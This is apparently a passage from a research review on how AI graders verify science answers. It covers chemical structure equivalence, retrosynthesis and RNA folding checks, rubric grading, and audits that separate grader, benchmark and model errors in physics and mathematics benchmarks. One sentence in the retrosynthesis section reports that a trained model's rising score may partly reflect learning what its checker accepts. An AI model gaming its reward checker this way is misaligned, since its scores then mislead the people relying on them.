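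The labelling rule also fails if approximations count as transformations. When x is small enough, 1 + 2x and 1 + 3x are both approximately 1. One could then transform 1 + 2x into 1 and 1 into 1 + 3x, which would make two clearly different answers equivalent. Experts would surely not go that far, but the rule sets no limit on approximation.

People labelled every item in the test and agreed on the label, so an absurd approximation would probably not have been marked "correct". The labels also seem to follow a pattern that a model can learn. SCI-Verifier-4B, which Zheng and colleagues trained on similar data, scored 17.6 points higher in physics than Qwen3-4B, a general model built on the same base. The difference was 13.0 points in mathematics, 9.8 in biology and 3.8 in chemistry.

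However, agreement between the experts does not show that they and the verifiers applied the same standard. If each expert had a 50% chance of accepting a kind of approximation, two experts would agree on half of such items by chance. Those items would stay in the test, though their labels could easily have been different. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the experts disagreed. An unwritten rule that the experts shared and general models lacked would also explain the training gains, although physics had the most room for improvement and the training may have taught other skills.

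Some of the low scores on rewritten answers therefore probably reflect a disputed standard rather than faulty judgement, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The chemistry instructions were at least as loose, listing "reflux", "room temperature" and "ice bath" as equivalents of 80 °C, yet verifiers scored higher in chemistry than in physics. The Taylor series and the decimal constants cannot explain the gap between physics and mathematics either, since the instructions for both subjects included them. GPT-5 may also have made as many as 51 of its 127 physics mistakes on real responses rather than rewritten answers.

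Zheng and colleagues could test this by recording whether the two answers to each physics item differ in algebra, units, rounding, an approximation or a convention. Experts could then relabel the items with a stated tolerance and regime, and the verifiers could judge them under the same rules. If the physics scores rose to the level of chemistry, the original standard was the main problem. If they stayed low mostly on items whose answers differ only in algebra, Zheng and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

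## Names, structures and multiple valid answers in chemistry and biology

Zheng and colleagues write that judgements outside mathematics and physics are "more straightforward once prerequisite knowledge is available". This is true of many chemical names and structures, because a program can reduce them to a canonical form. It is less true of descriptions that are correct but vague, and not true of questions with many correct answers, such as how to make a drug or which RNA sequence folds into a given shape.

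### One molecule, many names

An answer may give ethanol as ethyl alcohol, EtOH, C2H5OH, CCO or OCC. The last two are SMILES strings, which list bonded atoms in order and leave out most hydrogens. CCO is a carbon bonded to a carbon bonded to an oxygen, and OCC is the same chain read from the other end. To compare two strings, a program numbers each molecule's atoms by a fixed rule and uses that numbering to write a new string, called the canonical SMILES, which is the same for CCO and OCC.

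Different programs use different numbering rules, so a grader has to run both strings through the same program. InChI, a standard identifier, avoids this problem. Ethanol's identifier is InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3. The molecular formula comes first, followed by the chain (atoms 1 and 2 are carbons and atom 3 is the oxygen) and the hydrogens attached to each atom.

The formula C2H6O doesn't distinguish ethanol, a liquid at room temperature, from dimethyl ether, a gas. In dimethyl ether the oxygen sits between the two carbons, so its SMILES is COC and the chain in its InChI is 1-3-2. C2H5OH identifies ethanol by showing the OH group, but a grader needs a rule to read it and a lookup table to read EtOH.

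Once a program has both structures, it can always tell whether they are identical, and no limit like Richardson's theorem applies. A molecule has a finite number of atoms, so in the worst case the program could try every way of matching one molecule's atoms to the other's.

Systematic names are hard to compare as text because one molecule can have several valid names. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, accepted any name that the program OPSIN could convert into the intended structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its highest reasoning settings, correctly named 35% to 44% of the molecules in that test. In *Chem-R* (2025), which required an exact match with one stored name, the same model scored 1%. The two tests used different molecules, so the grading rule may not explain the whole gap.

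Scores in chemistry also depend on how well a program extracts the answer. When Runcie and colleagues used a better extraction program, DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50%.

### What a language model needs to know

A language model without chemistry software has to work out the structures itself. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, asked eight models whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule. The models' accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 96.7%, on a task that ordinary code can do. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.7% when it answered directly and 86.3% when it had to fill in a template of intermediate steps. It scored 100% when the prompt also supplied some correct intermediate results, so its errors seem to have come from reading the structures rather than comparing them.

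Matching a name to a structure is harder still. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models converted common names into SMILES correctly only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) gave older open models a SMILES string with the name of a similar but different molecule and asked whether the two matched. The models rejected 17.5% to 43.1% of these wrong names. A grader that made such mistakes would mark many wrong answers correct.

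The condition "once prerequisite knowledge is available" therefore matters a lot. OPSIN and a database supply most of the knowledge a grader needs, but Zheng and colleagues tested their verifiers without such tools.

### When two structures count as the same substance

Even when a structure is correct, the grader sometimes has to decide whether it is specific enough. Carvone has two mirror-image forms, one that smells of spearmint and one that smells of caraway. A SMILES string can specify the form, but many don't. If the reference answer is (R)-carvone and a model writes "carvone", the grader has to decide whether the question required the form to be specified. A grader that ignores the distinction will also accept (S)-carvone, which is the wrong substance.

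Tautomers are structures that readily turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. For example, 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone are tautomers with different canonical SMILES but the same standard InChI. However, the two main tautomers of pentane-2,4-dione have different standard InChIs, even though the liquid contains both.

Whether a grader should accept a different salt or hydrate also depends on the question. Copper sulfate and its blue hydrate, with five water molecules per unit, can both be correct answers to a question about which copper salt to use. But a mole of the hydrate weighs 56% more, so the difference matters if the next step is to weigh out the compound. Saadi and Wang avoided such cases. They started with 3,025 approved drugs and removed salts, mixtures, duplicates, invalid structures and molecules of extreme size, which left 1,553.

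Biologists have no equivalent of canonical SMILES for gene names, so graders rely on lists of synonyms. A list can record that HER2 and ERBB2 are names for the same human gene. But researchers have used MLL2 for two different genes, KMT2B and KMT2D, and only the context shows which one they mean. HER2 can also refer to the protein the gene encodes. Li and colleagues' labelling rule accepts any biologically accurate term and leaves such cases to the annotator's judgement.

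### Answers that are true but too broad

Ethanol is a polar protic solvent, but so are water and methanol, so the description doesn't identify ethanol. A grader that treated "polar protic solvent" as equivalent to all three would have to treat ethanol and methanol as the same answer.

Zheng and colleagues' instructions for rewriting answers often ignore this difference. The table sorts some of the forms that they list as equivalent.

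| Original answer | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, as a solvent | EtOH, CCO | "polar protic solvent", a 1:1 mixture with water |
| Yield of 85% | 0.85 | "quantitative yield", "trace product" |
| Nitrobenzene | C6H5-NO2 | its hydrate, "benzene derivative" |
| Acetic acid | ethanoic acid, CH3COOH | sodium acetate, C2H4O2 |
| Protein MKAILVVLLYTAA | the same sequence in three-letter codes | the sequence with T replaced by arginine |
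| RNA fold (((...))) | the pairs 1–9, 2–8 and 3–7 | the "near-optimal" fold (((..).)) |

(The protein with the replacement may still fold into the same shape, but it is a different sequence.)

Another of their examples asks for the SMILES string of a molecule with a long systematic name. One rewritten answer repeats the name from the question, which identifies the right molecule but doesn't answer the question. Another is a SMILES string with three nitrogen atoms, while the reference has four.

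The experts who labelled the rewrites could still mark the bad ones wrong, and their test of whether answers can be transformed into each other works better here than for Taylor series. A chemist can infer "polar protic solvent" from "ethanol" but can't infer "ethanol" from "polar protic solvent", so the broader answer fails. This may be one reason verifiers scored higher in chemistry than in physics, although the published data don't show how many disputed items were of this kind.

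Outside such a benchmark, people are often more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which concerns legal rather than scientific questions, a language model rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted, including some that were true but underspecified. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that the raters rejected. Model and human graders could disagree in the same way about a solvent question unless it specifies how precise the answer must be.

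### Many ways to make a molecule

Retrosynthesis is the task of finding starting materials from which a chemist can make a given molecule. There are usually several good answers, but a dataset taken from patents may record only one. *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019) argued that comparison with the recorded answer was not an adequate measure.

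In their instructions, Zheng and colleagues list two different reactions as equivalent answers for benzyl alcohol: treating benzaldehyde with a reducing agent, and treating benzyl chloride with sodium hydroxide. Both can produce benzyl alcohol, but they start from different compounds, so they are two valid answers rather than two forms of one. (The list also includes reductive amination, which makes amines, not alcohols.) Under the verifiers' instructions, however, "any deviation from gold" (the reference answer) is incorrect, so a verifier that followed them would reject the second reaction if the reference was the first.

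One alternative is a round-trip check, which tests whether the proposed starting materials would produce the target. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a second model to predict the product of the reaction. Their grader compares the canonical SMILES of that product with the target's.

The top suggestion from Lan and colleagues' first model matched the recorded starting materials for 57.5% of targets, but 83.1% of its top suggestions passed the round-trip check. At least 25.6% therefore passed the check without matching the record. When the team used the check as part of a training reward, the pass rate rose to 90.1%, while exact matches barely changed, at 57.9%. Some of that rise may only reflect the model learning what the checker accepts, because the same product-predicting model supplied the reward and the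 final score. Chemists who compared the trained model's suggestions with the recorded reactions for 131 targets preferred the suggestions in 71.8% of comparisons. They judged whether the reactions looked feasible, and nobody carried out the suggested ones.

The round-trip check can also fail because the second model predicts a product even if the starting materials would not react at all. Maziarz, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models*, compared such a check with a model trained on both possible and impossible reactions. They set both to accept about 95% of recorded reactions, yet the two gave partly different results on new suggestions. The round-trip check scored one retrosynthesis program much higher than the other model did. Anyone who uses a learned model as a functional check therefore has to measure its error rates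 too.

Some researchers keep reference answers but store more of them. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) describes a program that also accepts a shorter version of a recorded route if it starts by buying a compound that the full route makes. *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction* (2024) defends matching against known routes. Many programs count a search as successful if it ends in compounds that a chemist can buy, even when the reactions would fail. Matching rejects these false successes, so it can be better than a loose functional check, although it also rejects good routes that nobody has recorded.

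### Checking an RNA sequence by folding it

RNA design has a clearer functional test. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of building block, written A, C, G and U, and some of them pair up when the chain folds. In the notation ((((....)))), matching brackets mark paired positions and dots mark unpaired ones. The sequences GGCGAAAACGCC and CCGCAAAAGCGG can both form these four pairs, but they share only the unpaired AAAA in the middle.

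Each pair can be AU, UA, GC, CG, GU or UG, and each unpaired position can hold any of the four letters. So 6⁴ × 4⁴ = 331,776 sequences can form the pairs in this small example. Many of them would probably be more stable in another fold, but a grader with a single reference sequence would reject every other correct design.

*KnitNet* (Panescu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as correct if a folding program predicts exactly the target pairs. The grader needs only the target shape, not a reference sequence. Checking a design is also much easier than creating one. *Monte Carlo Inverse Folding* (2020) explains that a program can quickly compute the fold of a sequence, but that finding a sequence for a given fold is thought to be very hard.

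Similarity to a reference sequence is a poor measure of correctness, because changing one letter can alter the whole fold and a completely different sequence may still fold correctly. The design program in *RNAiFold 2.0* (2015) can force its sequences to differ from the natural one at positions that evolution has not conserved.

The verdict still depends on the folding program, so a benchmark should name the program and its version, just as a physics benchmark should state its tolerance. Panescu and colleagues used RibonanzaNet-SS for some kinds of target and ViennaRNA for others. They describe their successes as computational matches, and a real molecule may fold differently.

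Zheng and colleagues include RNA and protein design among their biology tasks, and their instructions correctly list different sequences with the same fold as acceptable. But their experts and verifiers probably did not predict the folds of long sequences by eye. Both may have marked a correct but unfamiliar sequence as wrong, and the benchmark would then count the verifier's mistake as a correct verdict. Running the sequences through a folding program would show how often this happened.

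### Grading explanations with a rubric

A question such as why an enzyme stops working at high temperature has no single standard answer and no simple functional test. Graders often use a rubric instead, a list of points that a good answer should contain. A person or a language model checks each point separately.

Researchers measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the legal test described above, the model and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. Given how often each accepted an answer, they would agree on 55.3% by chance, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

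Automated graders handle clear yes-or-no points fairly well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with human experts on 92% of checks on whether a proposed law met stated requirements. When the model scored the law's structure on a five-level scale, it matched the experts exactly only 66.7% of the time, but was within one level 98.5% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other about as much as the model disagreed with them.

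Broader judgements are less reliable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared pairs of answers to research tasks, and the best language model agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). On individual rubric points, the models were stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly satisfied points differently. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional rather than scientific reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.589 between two experts and 0.605 between the best model and the experts. Where experts agree no better than this, a verifier's low score may be due more to the rubric than to the verifier.

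*ChemExplain* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with eight chemists about the quality of exam questions as closely as the chemists agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model would agree with them as closely when grading answers.

### Discipline or answer type

Chemistry's one real advantage is that much of it is about molecules, which programs can compare exactly, and the list of synonyms and naming rules grows more complete every year. Biology has some of the same advantage through its gene and protein databases. But grading a boiling point requires the same unit conversions as grading a temperature in physics, and grading a formula for a reaction rate requires the same algebra as grading any other formula.

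Short answers explain much of the rest of the gap. A verifier can easily compare "mitochondrion" with "mitochondria", but short physics answers such as "photoelectric effect" and "photoemission" are just as easy to compare. Long sequences, which are common in biology, were the hardest answer type in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Some general-purpose models also did badly on the biology answers that Li and colleagues collected.

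Training results also suggest that chemistry is not simply easier. With training, Zheng and colleagues' verifiers improved much more in physics than in chemistry, and the larger one was then almost as accurate in physics (79.6%) as in chemistry (80.6%). The chemistry items that remained difficult may have required facts missing from the training data or had inconsistent labels. Checking the names and structures among them with OPSIN and canonical SMILES would distinguish between these explanations for at least that part of the test.

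## Grader errors, wrong answer keys and badly posed questions

Inconsistent labels can make a verifier look worse than it is, and faulty questions can do the same to the models that answer them. When an answer is marked wrong, the model may have made a mistake, but it's also possible that the grader rejected a correct answer, the question was badly posed, or the reference answer was wrong. An audit of six physics benchmarks found that the model's own mistakes were seldom the cause.

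### Telling the causes apart

In their audit, Ansari and colleagues gave each answer marked wrong one of three labels. A model error is an incorrect answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer. In a grader error, the grader rejects a correct answer to such a question. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or its reference answer, such as a contradiction, a missing assumption that readers cannot infer, or a miscalculation.

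An auditor has to understand a question before judging an answer to it. One question in PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, asks for an electron's time of flight to a detector and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as choices. The question gives neither a distance nor a speed, so no choice is justified, but the answer key gives 33 nanoseconds.

If the question makes sense, the auditor checks the reference answer. Another question concerns the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer, −√2, must be wrong because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The correct value is 2 − √2, which is what the model answered.

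The auditor judges the model's answer only after that, allowing for other forms and conventions. For a problem about a diver slowing down in water, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the equation of motion as m dV/dt = −bV². The reference answer has the same equation with the velocity written as dx/dt. The other parts also agreed, and the reviewer noted that "the two responses are identical", so the grader's score of 0 was a grader error. In a particle physics question, the model correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals, which is a model error.

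The question is checked before the model's reasoning, so a faulty question counts as a benchmark error even if the model also reasoned badly. The number of benchmark errors therefore cannot be taken as the number of correct answers.

The remedy for an error also depends on its cause. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The January 2026 changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a grader fault in one problem and a faulty statement in another. For the grader fault, Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that five model configurations had answered correctly. It had to rerun the models on the problem with the faulty statement, because they had originally answered a different question.

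### The audit of six physics benchmarks

The audit appeared in September 2026. A team led from Yale University recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to review text-only questions with definite final answers. Three of the benchmarks (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) consist largely of exercise and exam problems. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark, CritPt and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2,500-question test covering many subjects.

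For four benchmarks, the team ran GPT-5.6-Sol and reviewed only the questions on which the benchmark's own grader had marked the model wrong. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen questions. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, it had up to five attempts at each question and stopped once the grader accepted an answer. PHYBench's makers have published solutions to only 100 of its 500 questions, and the team asked for the rest but did not receive them.

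Physics PhD students labelled the rejections, with these results.

| Benchmark | Type of grader | Questions | Rejected | Grader errors | Benchmark errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | rules | 100 | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | rules | 100 | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | rules and a language model | 100 | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | language model | 202 | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

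Of the 250 rejections, 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and only 12 were model errors.

One of the 18 benchmark errors in UGPhysics concerns a particle on a spring with friction. The question asks whether, for some starting conditions, the particle can return to its equilibrium position sooner with less friction than critical damping requires. The answer key is "no", but the reviewer agreed with the model's answer of "yes", because critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting but not necessarily the fastest way to reach the equilibrium position.

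Specialists reviewed all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges, regardless of how the model had answered. There were too few specialists to review the other 14. They found faults in 30 CMT-Benchmark questions, repairing 29 and dropping one, and in 21 CritPt challenges, repairing 19 and dropping two. One faulty challenge asks for the energy of a lattice of spins to three decimal places without specifying whether the formula uses Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialist added the missing formula and left the task unchanged.

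The team could not count grader errors on CritPt or CMT-Benchmark. CritPt's grading server returns only a total score, and the team did not have CMT-Benchmark's grading code.

### Rules against language models

The audit allows a rough estimate of each grader's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts. PHYBench's grader accepted an answer to 44 questions and wrongly rejected the answers to 40 others. If all 44 accepted answers were correct, its recall was 44 out of 84, or 52%. The same calculation gives 35% for PRISM-Physics (26 of 74) and 96% for both UGPhysics (78 of 81) and HLE-Physics (104 of 108). By this estimate, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by rules alone, rejected about half or more of the correct answers, while UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, whose graders include a language model, rejected about one in 25.

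This comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules. PHYBench normally awards partial credit by edit distance, but Ansari and colleagues accepted an answer only if it scored the full 100 points. They also replaced UGPhysics's original language model, GPT-4o, with a much stronger one. Some HLE questions are multiple choice, which makes grading easier. On the other hand, PHYBench's grader had up to five chances to recognise a correct answer, so its recall on a single attempt was probably below 52%.

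The published examples of grader errors involve little algebra. A rule-based grader failed on the diver's velocity, and another on a rope tension with a square root in the denominator. A language-model grader rejected a correct formula for the force between the ends of a polymer chain. The answer used a minus sign to show that the force was attractive, and gave both the full expression and its limit for small extensions. The reference answer gave only the size of the force in that limit. Ansari and colleagues do not say how many of the 95 grader errors came from algebra, notation or conventions.

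Scores also depend on which language model does the grading. *Physics-R1* found that regrading open-ended physics answers with a different language model moved scores by up to 37 points and sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being tested. A benchmark's scores can therefore change a lot when its maintainer updates the grading model, even if the questions and answers stay the same.

### Where the higher scores came from

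Ansari and colleagues then calculated corrected scores. They excluded the faulty questions from the first four benchmarks, used the repaired versions of the other two, and had a language model grade the new answers to all six. The next table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over several attempts. The last column shows the highest score that the original verdicts could have produced on the smaller question set, assuming the model had scored zero on every excluded question.

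| Benchmark | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) | Most that leaving out questions could give (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 30.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 17.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 100 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 62.2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 41.9 |

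On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, leaving out questions accounted for less than 5 points of the increase. Nearly all of the increase came from the new grader, although the team also gave the models a new prompt, which may have made some answers easier to read.

The HLE-Physics score, by contrast, rose because the team removed 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed five times in a row. Removing only questions that a model got wrong always raises its score, and that effect is enough to explain the whole increase. Removing faulty questions is legitimate, and the model had solved many of these correctly but was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. But the team did not look for faults among the 104 questions that the model had passed. If ten of those were also faulty and the model had passed them on every attempt, removing them would lower the corrected score from 78.7%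 to 76.7%.

CMT-Benchmark is the cleanest of the six comparisons because the same language model graded the answers before and after the questions and reference answers were repaired. Apart from chance differences between runs, its 26-point increase therefore came almost entirely from those repairs.

CritPt is the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before the team repaired any of them, so repairs and exclusions added only about 5 points. The smaller question set could have raised the original 32.3% to 40.4% at most. The remaining 42 points of the increase must come from differences in the test procedure. The original score came from the company Artificial Analysis, which used CritPt's official grader and reference answers. The Yale team used a language model as grader. Because the official answers are secret, its own specialists worked out the reference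 answers. The team also let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools, but these are unlikely to be the main cause, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in the Yale test and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%.

CritPt's official grader could well reject many correct answers. It is a set of programs that require a model to put its answer into a code template. They check exact results to 12 significant digits by default, and every part of a multi-part answer must match. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* explains that CritPt uses programs because a language model's verdict can depend on wording, and because the physics may be too hard for it to judge. The average challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work.

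The Yale team gave each challenge to one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools. If the reviewer's tool and GPT-5.6-Sol made the same mistake, the wrong answer would count as correct. Only CritPt's makers can compare the specialists' answers with the official ones, which would show how often this happened. The makers of the six benchmarks do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

A separate audit supports the need for repairs. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic used different corrections and a different judge, so the scores are not directly comparable.

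### How reliable the labels are

Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 rejections independently and disagreed on 56 of them, or 29%. A third review settled each dispute. In 34 of the 56 cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. Half of those 34 came from PRISM-Physics, so its split between 48 grader errors and 26 benchmark errors is uncertain. In the other 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model was wrong in all 22, it would be at fault in at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the rejections were not the model's fault, unless the reviewers shared a bias. They may have, because each of them saw a preliminary AI-written review before choosing a label.

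The way the team selected questions also reduced the number of model errors the audit found. A model that solves a problem half of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing it five times in a row, so its occasional mistakes rarely reached the reviewers of PHYBench and HLE-Physics. In the corrected evaluation, the judge still rejected 34 of 348 attempts on PHYBench and 99 of 464 on HLE-Physics. Unless the judge was often wrong, the model made considerably more mistakes than the 3 and 8 found in the audit.

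False positives are a bigger gap. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions whose answers the original graders had accepted, and Ansari and colleagues do not report how often their own judge accepts wrong answers. Language models often err in that direction. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that the three best judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. If Ansari and colleagues' judge accepted every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, GPT-5.6-Sol's true accuracy would be 86.0% instead of 90.2% on PHYBench, and 69.5% instead of 78.7% on HLE-Physics. Even with such a poor judge, the PHYBench score would be far above the original 26.5%.

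Reviewing only rejected answers also misses faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faults in 15 older benchmarks by checking every question that at least one of several models got wrong. They point out that this gives only a lower bound on the number of faulty questions, because all the models may read an ambiguous question as its author did. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a method that uses statistics to find questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across models, which experts then review. This could also expose faulty questions that strong models pass.

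### Humanity's Last Exam by discipline

The Yale audit covers only physics, so it can't show whether physics questions are worse than others. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked questions from every discipline in HLE. Experts and language models first found 668 questions that were usable as they stood. The experts then corrected 1,143 others, and 689 remained uncertain.

Zhai and colleagues report the validity of problem statements only for the 1,832 questions outside the first group. They judged over 92% of these statements valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine, 73.3% in chemistry, and 30.0% in physics.

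Most of the physics statements that were not rated valid were uncertain rather than invalid. Zhai and colleagues put the uncertain share at roughly 67% to 77% for the disciplines with low validity. In physics, it can't be much above 67% if 30.0% of statements were valid, which leaves around 3% invalid. So about nine in ten of the physics statements on which the experts reached a decision were valid, much as in mathematics.

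A question may be labelled "uncertain" because it needs an unusual assumption, because the experts disagree, or because the team lacks the necessary expertise. Zhai and colleagues do not show, for each discipline, how often the cause was a missing assumption, which is a fault in the question, rather than a missing expert. The Yale audit suggests that many HLE physics questions are faulty, since specialists found benchmark errors in 86 of the 202 text-only questions. The two audits may differ partly because Ansari and colleagues had more physicists who could make a decision.

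The most common fault Zhai and colleagues found in physics questions was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete wording, at 57.1%. In mathematics, the most common was notation or formatting that changed the meaning, at 40.0%. This fits the idea that physics questions depend more on unstated conventions. However, Zhai and colleagues describe the number of physics faults as relatively small without giving it, so the physics percentage may rest on only a few questions.

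In the same 1,832 questions, however, Zhai and colleagues judged similar shares of the reference answers invalid in mathematics (36.8%) and in biology and medicine (38.2%). In physics, they judged fewer than 30% valid and around two thirds uncertain, so the share they could show to be invalid was much smaller than in mathematics. HLE's makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. This probably increased the number of wrong keys in every discipline, because a model fails a question whose key is wrong unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author.

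### Wrong keys and weak judges in mathematics

FrontierMath shows how hard it is to find errors in difficult questions. After experts reviewed a random sample a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. Later, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

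Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42% after a human review, up from a first estimate of 5%. The estimate rose because reviewers had become better at finding errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about AI, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

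Easier tests have fewer faults. In samples from six school-level mathematics benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found 76 badly written questions among 1,312, or about 6%, and only 7 with a wrong answer in the key. One question begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls".

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions and graders of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 14.6% of them and marked 5.6% as unsuitable for comparison with a reference answer, because they asked for a proof or an estimate, depended on an image, or had another serious fault. For 28 of the 61 problems whose original version included an image, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, but one judge marked all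 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

The two judges were GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained to grade answers. On the 4,181 suitable problems, they disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians checked 100 of these cases and found a faulty question or reference answer in 14. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether answers were equivalent. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded around 280 of GPT-5's answers, or nearly 7%. This estimate excludes answers that both judges misgraded.

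Some of these equivalences were easy, such as a fraction simplified in only one of the answers, but others were hard. One reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. Both give 1, 2, 4 and 7 for n from 1 to 4, but the mathematicians needed help from several language models to prove that the two expressions are always equal. GPT-5 mini accepted GPT-5's answer, but cases like this still support Zheng and colleagues' view that algebra makes answers hard to judge, at least for a weak judge.

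Omni-Judge's developers had not noticed how unreliable it was, because they tested it against GPT-4o. *Omni-MATH* (2024) reports high agreement between the two models and treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, so a judge that made the same mistakes as GPT-4o would score well.

A capable judge can also reject a correct answer when the key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to trust the key, marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons. Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically, so there are probably more such cases.

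### How much is grading and how much is question writing

The reasons for rejecting GPT-5.6-Sol's physics answers varied with the type of grader. On the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders, 68% of the rejections were grader errors and 30% were benchmark errors, meaning faulty questions or reference answers. On the two whose graders include a language model, 6% were grader errors and 87% were benchmark errors. With a good language model as grader, most of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from benchmark errors. These shares cover only the questions that a strong model failed in the audit. A weaker model would make more mistakes of its own, so both shares would be smaller.

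Faulty questions do not seem to be specific to physics. Three of the audits checked every question in a set of hard, expert-written problems, and they found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark, 38% of the audited part of CritPt, and 42% of FrontierMath. The share of faulty questions seems to depend more on difficulty than on whether the subject is physics or mathematics. No comparable audit in chemistry or biology separates grader errors from benchmark errors.

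Wrong keys also can't easily explain why verifiers scored low in physics on SCI-VerifyBench. A wrong key lowers the score of the model answering the question, but a verifier that correctly compares that answer with the key still gets full marks. A strong verifier might lose points if it detects the error and doesn't follow the key, although Zheng and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

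The low rate of grader errors on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics is more relevant to their claim. GPT-5 misjudged a quarter of the disputed physics answers in SCI-VerifyBench, whereas the language-model graders in the Yale audit wrongly rejected only about 4% of correct physics answers. The graders in the Yale audit may have been stronger judges than GPT-5, and nobody counted the wrong answers they accepted. But one would expect this difference if most physics answers are easy to compare with the reference and few are disputed.

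## Checking a solution without an answer key

The graders in the Yale audit had an answer key. Judging a solution from the question alone is usually harder, but the added difficulty varies by subject, and the ranking of disciplines by grader reliability can reverse. Verifiers often did worst in mathematics when they matched answers to a key, but mathematics is one of the subjects where checking without a key helps most.

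### Finding an answer and checking it

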